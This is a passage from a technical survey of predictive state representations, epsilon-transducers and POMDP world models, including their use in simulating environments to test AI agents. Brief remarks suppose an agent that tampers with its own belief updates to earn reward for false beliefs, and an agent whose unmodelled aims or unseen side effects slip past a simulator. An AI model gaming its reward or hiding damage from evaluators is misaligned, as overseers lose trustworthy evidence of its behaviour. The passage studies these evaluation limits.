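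This system has infinitely many causal states. An immediate reset has the same chance of giving a 1 after one float as after two, but the chances differ if the agent floats once more before resetting. The same happens with later pairs of counts, so no two counts give the same row. An epsilon-transducer for this system therefore has to count the floats since the last reset, without limit. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between floating and resetting, the count carries 2 bits of information on average. If it resets only one time in a hundred, the count carries about 8 bits. This figure grows without bound as resets become rarer, so the channel complexity is infinite even though the system has only five positions.

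The PSR needs no less memory than the causal state, because its five numbers take a different value for each count and so store the same information. They also need more and more decimal places as the count grows. After twenty floats, the chance that a reset shows 1 is already within 0.006 of its limit. Linear dimension measures how many coordinates a description needs, whereas statistical complexity measures how much information about the past those coordinates carry. An engineer fitting a model to data will usually care more about the number of coordinates, because it determines how many parameters must be estimated.

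Linear dimension can also overstate how many predictions an agent needs. Two of the five predictions, for an immediate reset and for a reset after one float, determine the count, so they would be enough for an agent that could use a nonlinear update. The gap is much larger in an example from Singh and colleagues, where the agent can rotate a ring of k bits left or right but can see and flip only one of them. A linear PSR needs 2^k core tests and a POMDP needs 2^k hidden states, but a nonlinear PSR needs only k + 1 tests. With ten bits, the linear PSR needs 1,024 tests and the nonlinear PSR needs 11.

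### More general than any finite POMDP

Littman and colleagues proved that a linear PSR never needs more tests than the smallest POMDP for the same system has hidden states. They call the list of a test's success probabilities from each hidden state its *outcome vector*. After any history, the prediction for the test is the average of its outcome vector, weighted by the belief state. With n hidden states, the outcome vectors have n entries, so at most n of them are linearly independent, and the predictions for those tests determine all the others. The proof also gives an algorithm for finding core tests in a known POMDP. It starts from the shortest tests, extends each one by a step, and keeps the extension if its outcome vector is linearly independent of those already kept.

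The converse is false, because some systems have a finite linear dimension but no finite POMDP. The standard example comes from Jaeger (2000), *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, which predates PSRs and studies processes without actions. Jaeger gave each symbol a matrix that updates the state when the symbol appears, as in a hidden Markov model. These *observable operator models* differ from hidden Markov models only in that their matrices and state vectors may contain negative numbers, as long as every sequence of symbols has a nonnegative probability. Singh and colleagues showed that they are equivalent to linear PSRs for processes without actions.

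Jaeger's example, the *probability clock*, emits the symbols a and b and has a state vector with three entries. When an a appears, the vector turns by 1 radian around a fixed axis and shrinks by half. When a b appears, it returns to its starting direction. After zero to six a's in a row, the probability that an a comes next is 0.55, 0.40, 0.31, 0.37, 0.73, 0.79 and 0.60, and it keeps rising and falling about every six steps. A full turn takes 2π steps, which is an irrational number, so the pattern never repeats exactly.

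No finite hidden Markov model can do this. *Expressiveness and Learning of Hidden Quantum Markov Models* (2019) traces the obstacle to the Perron–Frobenius theorem. Under that theorem, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix without negative entries is a real number, so repeatedly multiplying a belief by such a matrix can't keep turning it through an arbitrary angle. In the long run the belief either settles or falls into a cycle with a whole number of steps. Singh and colleagues likewise attribute the greater generality of PSRs to their parameters, which can be negative, whereas a POMDP's parameters are probabilities and can't be. Transducers with negative weights use the same freedom. If the angle is a simple fraction of a full turn, a hidden Markov model does exist, but it may need far more than three states.

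Allowing negative numbers makes it possible to write down PSR parameters that don't describe any process. According to *Quantum Tensor Networks, Stochastic Processes, and Weighted Automata* (2020), no algorithm can decide in general whether a given set of PSR parameters will ever produce a negative probability. The problem is easy to miss, even in the probability clock. Twelve years after the original article, *An improved probability clock* (Jaeger, 2012) reported that the clock's original starting vector gives negative probabilities for some angles of rotation, though not for the angle of 1 radian in the example. A different starting vector works for every angle.

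When an agent acts, a state may have to include predictions for alternative actions that the agent cannot both try, a difficulty that passive prediction doesn't have. Jaeger extended the operator models to systems with inputs, and the version that can be learned from data describes a state by the possible outcomes of a single fixed sequence of actions. Singh and colleagues show with a small example that this isn't enough. The system moves from a start state to one of three others, and any action then returns it to the start. On that return, action a produces a special observation only from state 1, and action b only from state 2. The agent can try only one of them before the system is back at the start, but a correct state description has to include predictions for both, since a alone cannot distinguish states 2 and 3 and b alone cannot distinguish states 1 and 3. A PSR can include both tests.

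### Learning the predictions from data

Tests consist of things an agent can do and see, which suggests that one could learn a PSR by counting. Jaeger showed how to do this for processes without actions. We choose k kinds of past event and k kinds of future event, then count how often each past event comes directly before each future event. These counts form a matrix V. We also count how often each past event is followed by the symbol a and then by each future event, which gives a matrix W. The update matrix for a is W times the inverse of V. The method uses no search and no starting guess, so it can't get stuck in a poor solution.

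The method requires someone to choose good events and the number k. Later *spectral* methods reduce this guesswork. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon, 2009) starts with far more histories and tests than the model needs and estimates a matrix of the joint probabilities of each history and test. If the system has linear dimension n, the true matrix has rank at most n, and any additional rank in the estimate is noise. Singular value decomposition finds the n directions in which the matrix varies most. The method keeps only those directions and computes an update for each action and observation, much as Jaeger did. With enough data, the result converges to the true model, up to a change of coordinates. In the new coordinates, each entry of the state is a linear combination of predictions and may lie outside the range from 0 to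 1, so one can no longer read it as the prediction for a single test.

Boots and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot in a square arena with coloured walls and an obstacle in the middle. The robot's only input was the 768 colour values from a 16-by-16-pixel camera. It could turn 15 degrees either way or not at all, while moving forward or staying put. The training data were 10,000 short runs of seven random actions each, and the learned state had just five numbers. The robot's task was to reach a view of the blue wall. The researchers fitted a reward to the learned state by linear regression and computed a policy with a planning method designed for POMDPs. From 100 random starting points, the robot reached its goal 78 times, by routes nearly as short as those of a planner that knew the robot's true position. In the other 22 trials it got stuck, for example by endlessly turning 15 degrees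 one way and then back. Boots and colleagues thought that a little randomness or lookahead would fix this. They also said that earlier PSR learners had not produced models accurate enough to plan with.

Convergence is guaranteed only if the linear dimension is finite. Jaeger thought most real systems probably have a very high or infinite dimension, in which case k is a compromise between detail and noise. With limited data, the learned model may also give negative probabilities, which Boots and colleagues replace with small positive ones.

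The method also assumes that the experimenter can reset the system to a known distribution of histories before each run. Without a reset, one can cut a single long record into pieces and treat each as a fresh start, but the agent's earlier actions then influence which histories occur, so the estimates are only approximately right. Littman and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty, which arises because outcomes depend on behaviour.

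The problem is worse with text. *PROMETHEUS* (2026) builds predictive states from scientific papers and company filings, which don't provide a clean sequence of actions and observations to count. Where the evidence is too thin for a probability, it scores how well the documents support a prediction. The result looks like a PSR, but the theorems about PSRs don't apply to such scores.

Other recent work keeps the principle but learns the state with neural networks. *VJEPA* (2026) presents its model as a neural PSR, in which a network compresses predictions about the future into a vector without reconstructing every pixel. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws on PSRs to transfer skills between tasks. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) learns a state for text-based environments that is required to preserve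 only the differences between histories that affect future outcomes. To handle larger problems, these approaches give up the short list of core tests and the guarantee of convergence. The textual model includes the reward at each step among the outcomes to predict, whereas *VJEPA* learns without access to rewards.

### Rewards that leave no trace

Littman and colleagues left reward out on purpose because they were interested in predicting a system, not controlling it. A PSR predicts everything the agent could observe, but *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows that this is not always enough to add reward later.

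In their main example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells. It earns 1 point for picking up a load at one end when it has none, and 1 point for dropping the load at the other end. It can see whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or somewhere between, but not whether it is carrying a load. The POMDP has ten states, one for each cell with and without a load, but the linear dimension is 5. The PSR merges the loaded and unloaded states for each cell because no test could tell them apart.

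The best linear approximation to the reward then gives half a point for every step at either end, loaded or not. The best policy for the original task is to go back and forth, but under the approximation it is to walk to one end and stay there. In Baisero and Amato's simulations, the back-and-forth policy scored 4.5 on the true task, random moves scored 1.2, and the policy from the PSR scored 0.6, even though it scored 9.1 on the PSR's approximate reward.

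In general, a linear PSR can represent the reward exactly if, for every action, the vector of rewards it earns in each hidden state is a weighted sum of the core tests' outcome vectors. This condition is also necessary if the agent may start from any belief. It can be too strict for a fixed start. For example, if two indistinguishable states are always equally likely and carry rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward is always 1/2, which the PSR can still represent. A PSR with as many core tests as hidden states always meets the condition, but the more compact PSRs, which are the theory's main attraction, may fail it.

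Even a nonlinear formula could not compute the reward from the predictions in the corridor. An agent that has just reached the loading end empty has the same predictions for every future experiment as one that loaded there a moment ago and then stayed, but the rewards for their next action differ. The two histories belong to the same causal state, so the environment's epsilon-transducer also fails to distinguish them, even though it predicts optimally. Baisero and Amato's proof contains a more extreme case, an environment that always shows the same observation. Every prediction is then certain and the predictive state never changes, although hidden states and rewards may keep changing.

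Of 63 standard test problems, 8 failed the condition. Baisero and Amato could solve 6 of these 8 in a reasonable time, and in 5 of the 6 the approximate reward led to a worse policy than the true one. When the approximation fails, it tends to fail badly. We can infer little from this sample about how common such rewards are outside textbooks.

Baisero and Amato fix this by predicting rewards along with observations. They add a final action to each test and predict the probability that the test succeeds times the expected reward of that action afterwards. A dummy action with a constant reward of 1 recovers the ordinary test predictions. The mathematics of core tests still applies, with no more core items than hidden states, and the resulting policies matched those of the POMDP in all six problems. An older alternative is to let the agent observe its reward at every step. This changes the problem,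 because the agent can then use the reward as evidence about the hidden state. In practice, the reward may also be available only during training.

The repair adds information that the environment's responses don't contain. Someone has to specify the value of each hidden state before the extended predictions have a value. The predictions could represent either agent's preference in the button example, but they cannot represent the difference that the goal in the corridor concerns.

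### Rewards defined on predictions

One could also decide that a reward of that kind is not a sensible goal. Vanessa Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, considers goals that an agent pursues without perceiving the result, such as a donor in Dominica who pays to save somebody in Africa. Kosoy argues that if such a goal is modeled as a POMDP whose reward depends on the hidden state, the reward may be impossible to learn about. If two hypotheses assign opposite rewards to states that look the same under every experiment, and recommend opposite actions, no experience will help the agent choose. Kosoy compares this to the donor caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition has no observable effects.

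Kosoy therefore attaches rewards to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state specifies, for each action, the probabilities of the observations that would follow and the next instrumental state after each observation. It is a whole row of the system-dynamics matrix. A reward is a continuous function of that row. If a row is a mixture of two others, its reward must also be the same mixture of their rewards, because no experiment can distinguish the mixed state from a lottery between the two.

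Kosoy proves that every reward of this type corresponds to an experiment, in which the agent follows a policy that is certain to stop eventually and computes a score from what it saw. The expected score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. Running the experiment may reduce the agent's reward. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maker that shapes scrap metal inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look, but doing so makes the machinery ruin whatever is inside. So it should look occasionally to learn what the levers do, and otherwise keep the shutter closed. Kosoy also bounds the *regret*, the reward lost through not knowing the environment from the start, of a learner that alternates between acting and running such experiments. The bound covers environments in which the agent sees every state's label but doesn't know what the labels mean.

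For a finite POMDP, Kosoy's restriction allows the same rewards as Baisero and Amato's condition. This is because a function that respects mixtures is a weighted sum of core-test predictions, which is exactly what a linear PSR can represent. Baisero and Amato see the exclusion of other rewards as a defect of the model, while Kosoy considers those rewards themselves defective.

The corridor is an awkward case for Kosoy's view, because carrying goods is an ordinary task. A real load would matter to someone waiting at the far end, but this agent never meets that person, and an instrumental state covers only what the agent could observe. Kosoy also allows a wider class of *semi-instrumental* rewards, which may depend on the history so far. The corridor task belongs to this class, since an agent that remembers which end it visited last knows whether it has a load. But the class is too wide. For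 any policy, one can construct a semi-instrumental reward that makes it optimal, for instance by rewarding the agent each time its last action was the one the policy prescribes, so we learn nothing about an agent from the fact that it maximises some reward of this kind. Kosoy suggests that the narrower class is the better model of goal-directed behaviour, because its rewards depend only on the state of the environment.

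Kosoy points out a limit of the narrower class. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save its client only by stepping in front of a bullet. If the formalism represents the robot's destruction as a special observation that repeats forever, the robot's observations after that point are the same whether or not the client survives. Both outcomes are therefore the same instrumental state and have the same reward.

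## Belief states and the smallest world model for a decision problem

In the corridor task, the agent's predictions were the same with and without a load, so a predictive state could not represent the reward for delivering one. A POMDP avoids this problem because it attaches rewards to hidden states. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1996), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, used methods from operations research to find the best actions in such models. The journal version, Kaelbling et al. (1998), defines a POMDP by six parts:

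- a finite set of hidden states s
- a finite set of actions a
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s
- a finite set of observations o
- observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), which depend on the action and the state it leads to

The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its future rewards. A discount factor below 1 usually shrinks each reward for every step of delay, which keeps the sum finite.

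### Why the belief is enough

The agent can't see the state, so it keeps a belief b over the states. If it takes action a and observes o, its new belief is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), divided by P(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over all old states s. The sum carries the old belief through the action, and the factor O then favours the states in which the observation was likely.

Kaelbling et al. describe a robot in a row of four cells, with a goal in cell 3. The robot can see only whether it is at the goal. When it tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west, unless a wall at either end of the row blocks it. It starts with probability 1/3 for each of cells 1, 2 and 4. If it tries to move east and doesn't see the goal, these probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it tries again and still doesn't see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and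 0.74. The probability of cell 4 rises because a robot there usually stays in place when it tries to move east, whereas a robot in cell 2 would probably have reached the goal.

To choose well, the agent needs the expected reward of each action, the probability of each observation that might follow, and the belief it would hold after each observation. The expected reward is Σ b(s) R(s, a), and the other two also depend on the past only through the belief b. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore leave the agent with the same decision problem, and some optimal policy depends only on the belief. Kaelbling et al. call this a *belief MDP*, an ordinary decision problem whose visible state is the belief.

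They remark that the agent seems to earn rewards merely for believing that it is in a good state. This does no harm as long as the agent updates its belief correctly from a correct model, because the belief then gives the true probability of each state. An agent with a wrong model, or one that could tamper with its own updates, could earn rewards for a false belief.

### The tiger problem

The web page *Tiger* describes a classic POMDP in which an agent faces two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a treasure, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent can open a door or listen for the tiger. In the usual version, the agent loses 1 point each time it listens, and listening indicates the correct door 85% of the time. The agent gains 10 points for finding the treasure and loses 100 for finding the tiger.

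Each report multiplies the odds that the tiger is behind the door it indicates by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A report for the left door and one for the right cancel out, so the belief depends only on the *lead*, the number of reports for one door minus the number for the other. If p is the probability that the tiger is behind the door with more reports, opening the other door earns 10p − 100(1 − p) points on average.

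| Lead | Belief p | Average reward for opening now | Average total for waiting for this lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

The last column subtracts the points the agent expects to lose by listening. If the game ends when the agent opens a door, the best policy is to wait for a lead of three. If a new game starts after each door and the agent wants the most points per step, a lead of two is better, because more listening delays the next treasure.

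Predicting the reports exactly requires infinitely many causal states, one for each possible lead. This is because the next report agrees with the leading door with probability 0.15 + 0.7p, which is 0.745 at a lead of one, 0.829 at two and 0.846 at three, and keeps rising towards 0.85 without reaching it. The best policy for a single game needs only seven states, from a lead of three for the left door to a lead of three for the right. Kaelbling and colleagues showed that such a finite controller can sometimes be extracted from the solution to a POMDP.

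The rewards determine where the policy changes from listening to opening, but they don't affect the beliefs. If opening the tiger's door gave 0 points, the agent should open after one report. If it took away 1,000 points, the agent should wait for a lead of four reports. An agent that gained 10 points for finding the tiger and lost 100 for finding the treasure should listen exactly as before and then open the other door.

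The same separation holds in any POMDP. A plan that specifies what to do after each observation has an expected value in each hidden state. Its value at a belief is the average of these values, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. Kaelbling et al. take the maximum of these linear functions over all plans, which divides the space of beliefs into regions, each with one best plan. With a single decision left in the tiger problem, for example, the agent should listen if p is between 0.1 and 0.9. Changing the rewards can move the borders between regions, but it doesn't change the beliefs or how they are updated.

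### Many worlds behind one interface

The tiger problem has one model with two states, one for each position of the tiger, and another with a state for every lead. An agent can't tell by acting and listening which model is producing its observations. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) use the freedom to choose between such models to find more efficient simulations for testing AI agents before release. The title refers to the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment, in which a brain receives its sensations from a computer and can't tell that it has no body.

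An *interface* gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions, where no outcome depends on later actions. It is a causal channel that starts at a definite moment and need not be stationary. A *world model* for the interface is a sequence of hidden states in which the present state and action contain everything about the past that matters for the present outcome, and later actions do not affect earlier states. If the next state also depends only on the present state, action and outcome, the world model is a transducer.

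Every interface has at least one transducer, the one whose state is the complete history. Rosas and colleagues compare it to Funes, the Borges character who cannot forget anything. Its opposite, which they call "Sunef the prophet", fixes its response to every possible sequence of actions at the start and afterwards only looks up those responses. In the tiger problem, it would fix the result of every future listen before the game began.

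A POMDP is a transducer of a particular kind. A general transducer draws the outcome and the next state together, with probability κ(y, s′ | s, a). In the form of POMDP that Rosas and colleagues use, the outcome y consists of an observation o and a reward r, and the probability splits into three factors:

κ(o, r, s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a) × O(o | s) × P(r | s, a).

Here the observation depends on the state before the action, which is only a different timing convention. The observation does not affect the world's next state, but in a belief model it does affect the next belief. Transducers cover both cases, so the same mathematics applies to a model of the world and to a model of what someone knows about it.

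### Merging states

*Bisimulation* shrinks a transducer by merging states that behave alike into classes. Two states may share a class if, under every action, each combination of an outcome and a next class has the same probability from both states. Rosas and colleagues state a looser definition, which compares the outcomes and the next classes separately, but their proof uses the stricter condition. The looser definition is enough for their POMDPs but not for every transducer, since an outcome may be correlated with the next state.

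In one of their examples, a robot handles a deck of cards but sees only the colour of the top card. At each step it either moves this card to the bottom or shuffles the deck. A deck of two red and two black cards, all with different faces, has 24 possible orders. The faces never affect what the robot sees, so bisimulation merges all orders with the same sequence of colours, which leaves six states.

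To find out whether an even smaller model exists, Rosas and colleagues calculate the *canonical dimension*. This is the number of linearly independent outcome vectors, the lists of success probabilities that Littman and colleagues used to find core tests. They state that no transducer for the interface has fewer states if the canonical dimension equals the number of states and the beliefs that an agent can reach span the same number of dimensions. Without the second condition, the world might, for example, have a state that it never enters, which we could delete. The six-state deck meets both conditions, because the robot can learn the complete order of colours and each order can produce a sequence that no other order can.

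Bisimulation doesn't always find the smallest model. Suppose state A always emits 0 and state B always emits 1. From state C, the world moves to A or B with equal probability and emits that state's symbol. No two of these states behave alike, so bisimulation merges nothing. But a world that starts in C is indistinguishable from one that starts in A or B with equal probability, so C is unnecessary. Rosas and colleagues know of no general algorithm that finds the smallest ordinary transducer.

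The problem becomes easy if the weights can be negative, as in Jaeger's observable operator models. Rosas and colleagues call such a transducer a *generalised transducer* and use singular value decomposition to remove its redundant dimensions.

A small example shows the price. A box displays one of four cards at random. The agent then asks one of two yes-or-no questions, and the card determines the answer. Afterwards the box forgets the card and displays a new one. The cards stand for the answers yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. An ordinary transducer needs a separate state for each card, because each gives a different pair of certain answers. A generalised transducer can leave out the no-no card and represent it as

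(yes-no) + (no-yes) − (yes-yes).

The probability of "yes" is then 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for the first question and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for the second, as it should be. But this requires the box to hold the yes-yes card with probability −1. No simulation can draw a state with that probability, and nobody can interpret the result as a statement about which state the world is in.

A simulator can still generate outcomes from such a model by carrying the whole vector of weights forward and drawing only the next outcome from it. But this vector, like the predictions in a PSR, stores as much about the past as the causal state does. In the tiger problem, this means storing a count that can grow without limit, whereas a simulator that stores the tiger's location needs one bit.

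### The model an agent could compute

A state such as "the tiger is on the left" contains information that the agent doesn't have. Rosas and colleagues call a world model *predictive* if its present state reveals nothing about future outcomes beyond what the history already reveals. A belief model is predictive, and so is the complete history. They prove that reducing any predictive world model as much as possible by bisimulation produces the epsilon-transducer.

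A predictive state makes the same predictions as any history that leads to it, so merging all states with equal predictions leaves exactly the causal states. Suppose one agent attributes the noises to a tiger and another attributes them to a faulty loudspeaker. If both predict perfectly, their beliefs concern different things but reduce to the same causal states. Rosas and colleagues conclude that the epsilon-transducer describes everything an agent could learn through its interface. Finding out whether a particular agent has learned it requires experiments.

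As with the Simple Nonunifilar Channel, models that aren't predictive can be smaller.

| Interface | Smallest ordinary transducer | Smallest generalised transducer | Epsilon-transducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger problem, restarting after each door | 2 | 2 | infinite |
| Deck of four cards | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Box with two questions | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The deck has eleven causal states. Six are the possible orders of colours, for a robot that knows the order, and five are states of partial knowledge. Rosas and colleagues suggest that the robot only has to count the red and black cards since the last shuffle. These counts are not enough once the first card comes round again. A robot that has seen red and then black expects the same next card as one that has seen black and then red, but the two will later see those cards return in different orders.

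An evaluator therefore has to choose among three kinds of model. A model that allows negative weights needs the fewest coordinates, but its states are unreadable. The epsilon-transducer shows what an agent could know, but it may need infinitely many states even when the world has only two. An ordinary model of the world is easy to run and read, but it contains facts that the agent can't discover, and there may be no practical way to find the smallest one.

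### Running a model backwards

An evaluator who wants to know how a test went wrong can use a *reversible* transducer, which starts from the bad state and generates earlier states and outcomes step by step. Rosas and colleagues prove that this works exactly when the previous state depends only on the next state and the action between them.

Hidden Markov models without inputs always meet this condition, but many transducers don't. Suppose the deck of cards starts in a known order. After a shuffle, the new order contains no information about the previous one, which depends on how many cards the robot moved before shuffling. Stepping backwards therefore requires knowing the earlier actions too. If the robot can only move the bottom card to the top, every action can be undone and the model is reversible.

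Even when a model isn't reversible, one can still calculate a *retrodictive belief*, the probability of each starting state given everything that happened later. Rosas and colleagues obtain it from a table of the joint probabilities of each pair of starting and final states. The totals for each final state give the ordinary belief, and the totals for each starting state give the retrodictive one.

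Take the robot that twice tried to move east and didn't see the goal. The joint probabilities are:

| | Now in cell 1 | Now in cell 2 | Now in cell 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started in cell 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Started in cell 2 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Started in cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 1 |

If the robot is in cell 2 now, it must have started in cell 1 or 2. A start in cell 2 has become improbable, because a robot that started there would usually have reached the goal on its first move.

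Rosas and colleagues hope that evaluators could use such calculations to find "danger zones", states that tend to lead to bad outcomes. The calculation takes the agent's actions as given, so evaluators can use it to trace a failure to an earlier state of the world, but not to explain why the agent acted as it did. It also gives only the probabilities of earlier states. To show that one of them caused the failure, an evaluator would have to change that state and rerun the simulation.

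### Splitting a large transducer

The number of combined states grows quickly in a realistic world with many parts. Four independent parts with ten states each need 40 states in total if we model them separately, but 10,000 if we model them as one transducer. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) studies when a large transducer can be split into smaller ones that pass their outputs forward.

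A transducer that turns input X into output Y can be joined to a second one that turns X and Y into output Z. The joint transducer's state is the pair of their states, and the probability of each joint step is the product of the probabilities of the two separate steps.

To reverse this, they need a test of whether some variables could be the output of a transducer that the other variables drive. Suppose the candidate module has inputs X, outputs Y and memory R. Their measure, *intransducibility*, adds up over all times t the conditional mutual information

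I(outputs from t on and memory after t ; everything before t | memory at t, inputs from t on).

Conditional mutual information measures how much information one thing gives about another when some facts are already known. If the sum is zero, the module's current memory and its inputs from now on contain everything about the past that matters for its future, so a transducer can produce the outputs.

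The procedure looks for the smallest set of variables, together with some of the hidden memories, that passes this test. The remaining memories must also be able to generate the remaining variables without this set. The procedure then removes the set as the last module in the chain and repeats the search on the rest until nothing more can be split off. Several sets may be equally small, so the result may not be unique.

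Boyd and colleagues illustrate this with a rover on Mars. The visible variables are the motor and heater commands, the camera image, the sun's brightness, the outside temperature, the measured internal temperature and the battery voltage. The hidden variables are the rover's position, the weather, the battery's charge and the true internal temperature.

1. The camera image depends on the motor commands only through the position, so the image and the position form the first module to be removed.
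2. The voltage can't be separated from the temperature, because the battery's efficiency depends on how warm it is. The temperature can't be separated from the voltage either, because the heater needs power. Together they pass the test and form one module.
3. Brightness and outside temperature depend on the weather and not on the commands, so they form a third module.
4. The motor and heater commands remain, as the source that drives the others.

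This example is a thought experiment, and Boyd and colleagues report no tests on data. With seven visible variables and four hidden ones, the first step already involves about 2,000 combinations. Each requires estimates of information over long histories, which Boyd and colleagues acknowledge may be impossible to compute in practice.

*Acausality* is a simpler measure that can be used when the hidden variables are unknown. It adds up the information that past outputs carry about future inputs once the past inputs are known. Suppose Y repeats a random sequence X one step late. The measure is zero if X is the input, but one bit at every step if Y is the input, because the last value of X reveals the next value of Y. If Y copies X immediately, the measure is zero in both directions.

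Both tests assume no feedback from outputs to later inputs. If the rover switches on its heater because the voltage or temperature has changed, its later inputs carry information about earlier outputs, and the test can fail even though the environment is an ordinary transducer. Boyd and colleagues leave feedback to future work, although they describe the rover's heating decisions as depending on past voltage. For now, the method suits records in which the commands don't respond to the readings, such as a trial with random commands.

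They also prove that two epsilon-transducers joined in this way form the epsilon-transducer of the whole, so one could find the causal states of each part separately. The theorem holds only if the first part can produce the inputs that distinguish the states of the second. This condition fails, for example, when a source of 0s drives the Odd NOT channel.

### Leaving out what a goal does not need

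All the exact reductions above treat every difference in outcomes as equally important. If a clock hangs on the wall in the tiger problem, an exact model needs twelve times as many states to track the hour, although the hour has no bearing on which door to open.

Boyd and colleagues show how to use a goal to remove whole modules. By day, the rover has to reach a waypoint and the sun easily recharges its battery, so the designer keeps only the navigation module. At night, the rover stands still and has to avoid freezing, so the designer drops navigation and keeps weather, power and temperature. The designer makes these choices from knowledge of the reward, since neither information measure includes the reward.

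Bisimulation with the reward as the only outcome can't reliably automate this choice, because it can delete observations the agent needs. In the tiger problem, it would keep the tiger's position but delete the reports, because listening gives a reward of −1 whatever the agent hears. An agent in the reduced world could only guess where the tiger is. A reward-aware reduction therefore has to keep any observation that could improve a later decision, and identifying those observations may require solving much of the decision problem first.

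Another option is to merge states that are only approximately alike. Rosas and colleagues leave this to future work, and the tiger problem shows a difficulty. Suppose we stop counting when the lead reaches four. The predicted probabilities for the next report are then wrong by less than 0.001. But if the true lead is twenty and four contradictory reports arrive, the capped count falls to zero, while the correct belief is still almost certain. Four wrong reports in a row happen about once in 2,000 times, so the model is accurate on average but badly wrong in rare cases. The accuracy needed also depends on the rewards. An error of 0.01 in the belief changes the expected reward for opening a door by 1.1 points in the original game, and by 10.1 points if the penalty for opening the tiger's door is raised to 1,000.

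Someone testing an unfamiliar agent has good reason to keep more in the world model than the official reward requires, because they may not know what the agent is pursuing. For instance, a simulator with only the rover's navigation module could not reveal that the rover prefers to run down its battery.

Even an exact model of the interface omits anything that never affects what the agent observes, such as the load in the corridor. If a robot breaks a vase behind it and will never see the vase again, the simulation omits the damage. The evaluator can include it by adding the vase to the list of outcomes. But the epsilon-transducer for that longer list no longer describes what the robot itself could learn, and the evaluator has to think of the vase before the test begins.

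## Predicting the environment, the agent, or the two together

A record of an interaction contains the agent's actions and observations, so people can use it to predict what the environment would show after any actions, what the agent would do after any observations, or how the exchange will continue. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* treats these as three separate targets, each with its own causal states. Baltieri and colleagues argue that we should settle which of the three an AI system's internal state belongs to before we ask whether that state is a belief about the world.

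The *environment channel* gives the probabilities of observations for every sequence of actions. A planner needs it to compare actions. Two pasts share a causal state of this channel exactly when they agree on

P(future observations | future actions, past), for every sequence of future actions.

The *agent channel* gives the probabilities of actions for every sequence of observations, so it describes the agent's policy. Here two pasts must agree on

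P(future actions | future observations, past), for every sequence of future observations.

The *joint process* is the sequence that the agent and the environment actually produce together. Nothing outside the loop drives it, so the rule has no inputs, and two pasts must agree on

P(future actions and observations | past).

The first two rules lead to epsilon-transducers and the third to an ordinary epsilon-machine. In all three, the past consists of all actions and observations so far. Two pasts can give the same prediction under one rule and different predictions under another, so the three sets of causal states can differ.

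### A hidden bit with a noisy reading

Baltieri and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that contains one hidden bit. The agent has two actions. *Reset* replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin toss, and *hold* leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit, and the reading is wrong with a fixed probability, say 20%.

Each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each reading of 0 divides them by 4. If a reset and the holds after it all give a 1, the belief that the bit is 1 rises through 0.8, 0.94, 0.985 and 0.996 but never reaches 1. The probability that the next hold will give a 1 also rises, through 0.68, 0.765 and 0.791 towards 0.8. The environment channel therefore has infinitely many causal states, for the same reason that the tiger problem does.

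The environment is now connected to a controller with three memory states. In the first state, the controller resets. In the second, it holds, then returns to the first state if the reading is 0. If the reading is 1, it moves to the third state, holds once more and returns to the first state regardless of the reading, so it never holds more than twice in a row.

The agent channel has three causal states, which are the controller's memory states. The joint process has five:

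| Joint state | Belief that the bit is 1 | Chance that the next reading is 1 | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to reset | irrelevant | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| First hold, after reading 1 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| First hold, after reading 0 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| Second hold, after readings 1, 1 | 0.94 | 0.765 | 0.136 |
| Second hold, after readings 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.064 |

The belief doesn't matter in the first row because the reset is about to erase the bit. From the last column, the joint process stores about 2.10 bits, while the controller stores 1.52.

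One might expect to get the joint states by pairing each environment state with each agent state. When the pair is enough to predict the loop, the number of pairs that actually occur is an upper limit on the number of joint states. Nine pairs occur here, since the controller can arrive at a reset with any of five beliefs, and the joint process merges those five into one. The following pasts, each counted from the last reset, show how the three groupings disagree:

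| Two pasts | Environment state | Agent state | Joint state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings 0, 1 and readings 1, 0 | same | different | different |
| Reading 1 and reading 0 | different | same | different |
| Readings 1, 1, 1 and readings 0, 0 | different | same | same |

In the first row, both pasts leave the belief at 0.5, but the controller will hold after one and reset after the other. In the last row, the beliefs are 0.985 and 0.06. This difference would matter a great deal if the next action were hold, but the controller will reset after both pasts, so the difference affects neither its behaviour nor the joint process.

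### Actions the agent never takes

The joint process is finite only because the controller never makes long runs of holds. Baltieri and colleagues define a version of the environment model that leaves out such futures. They call an action supported after a given past if the agent has a positive probability of taking it. For supported actions, the *support-restricted* model takes its predictions from the joint process:

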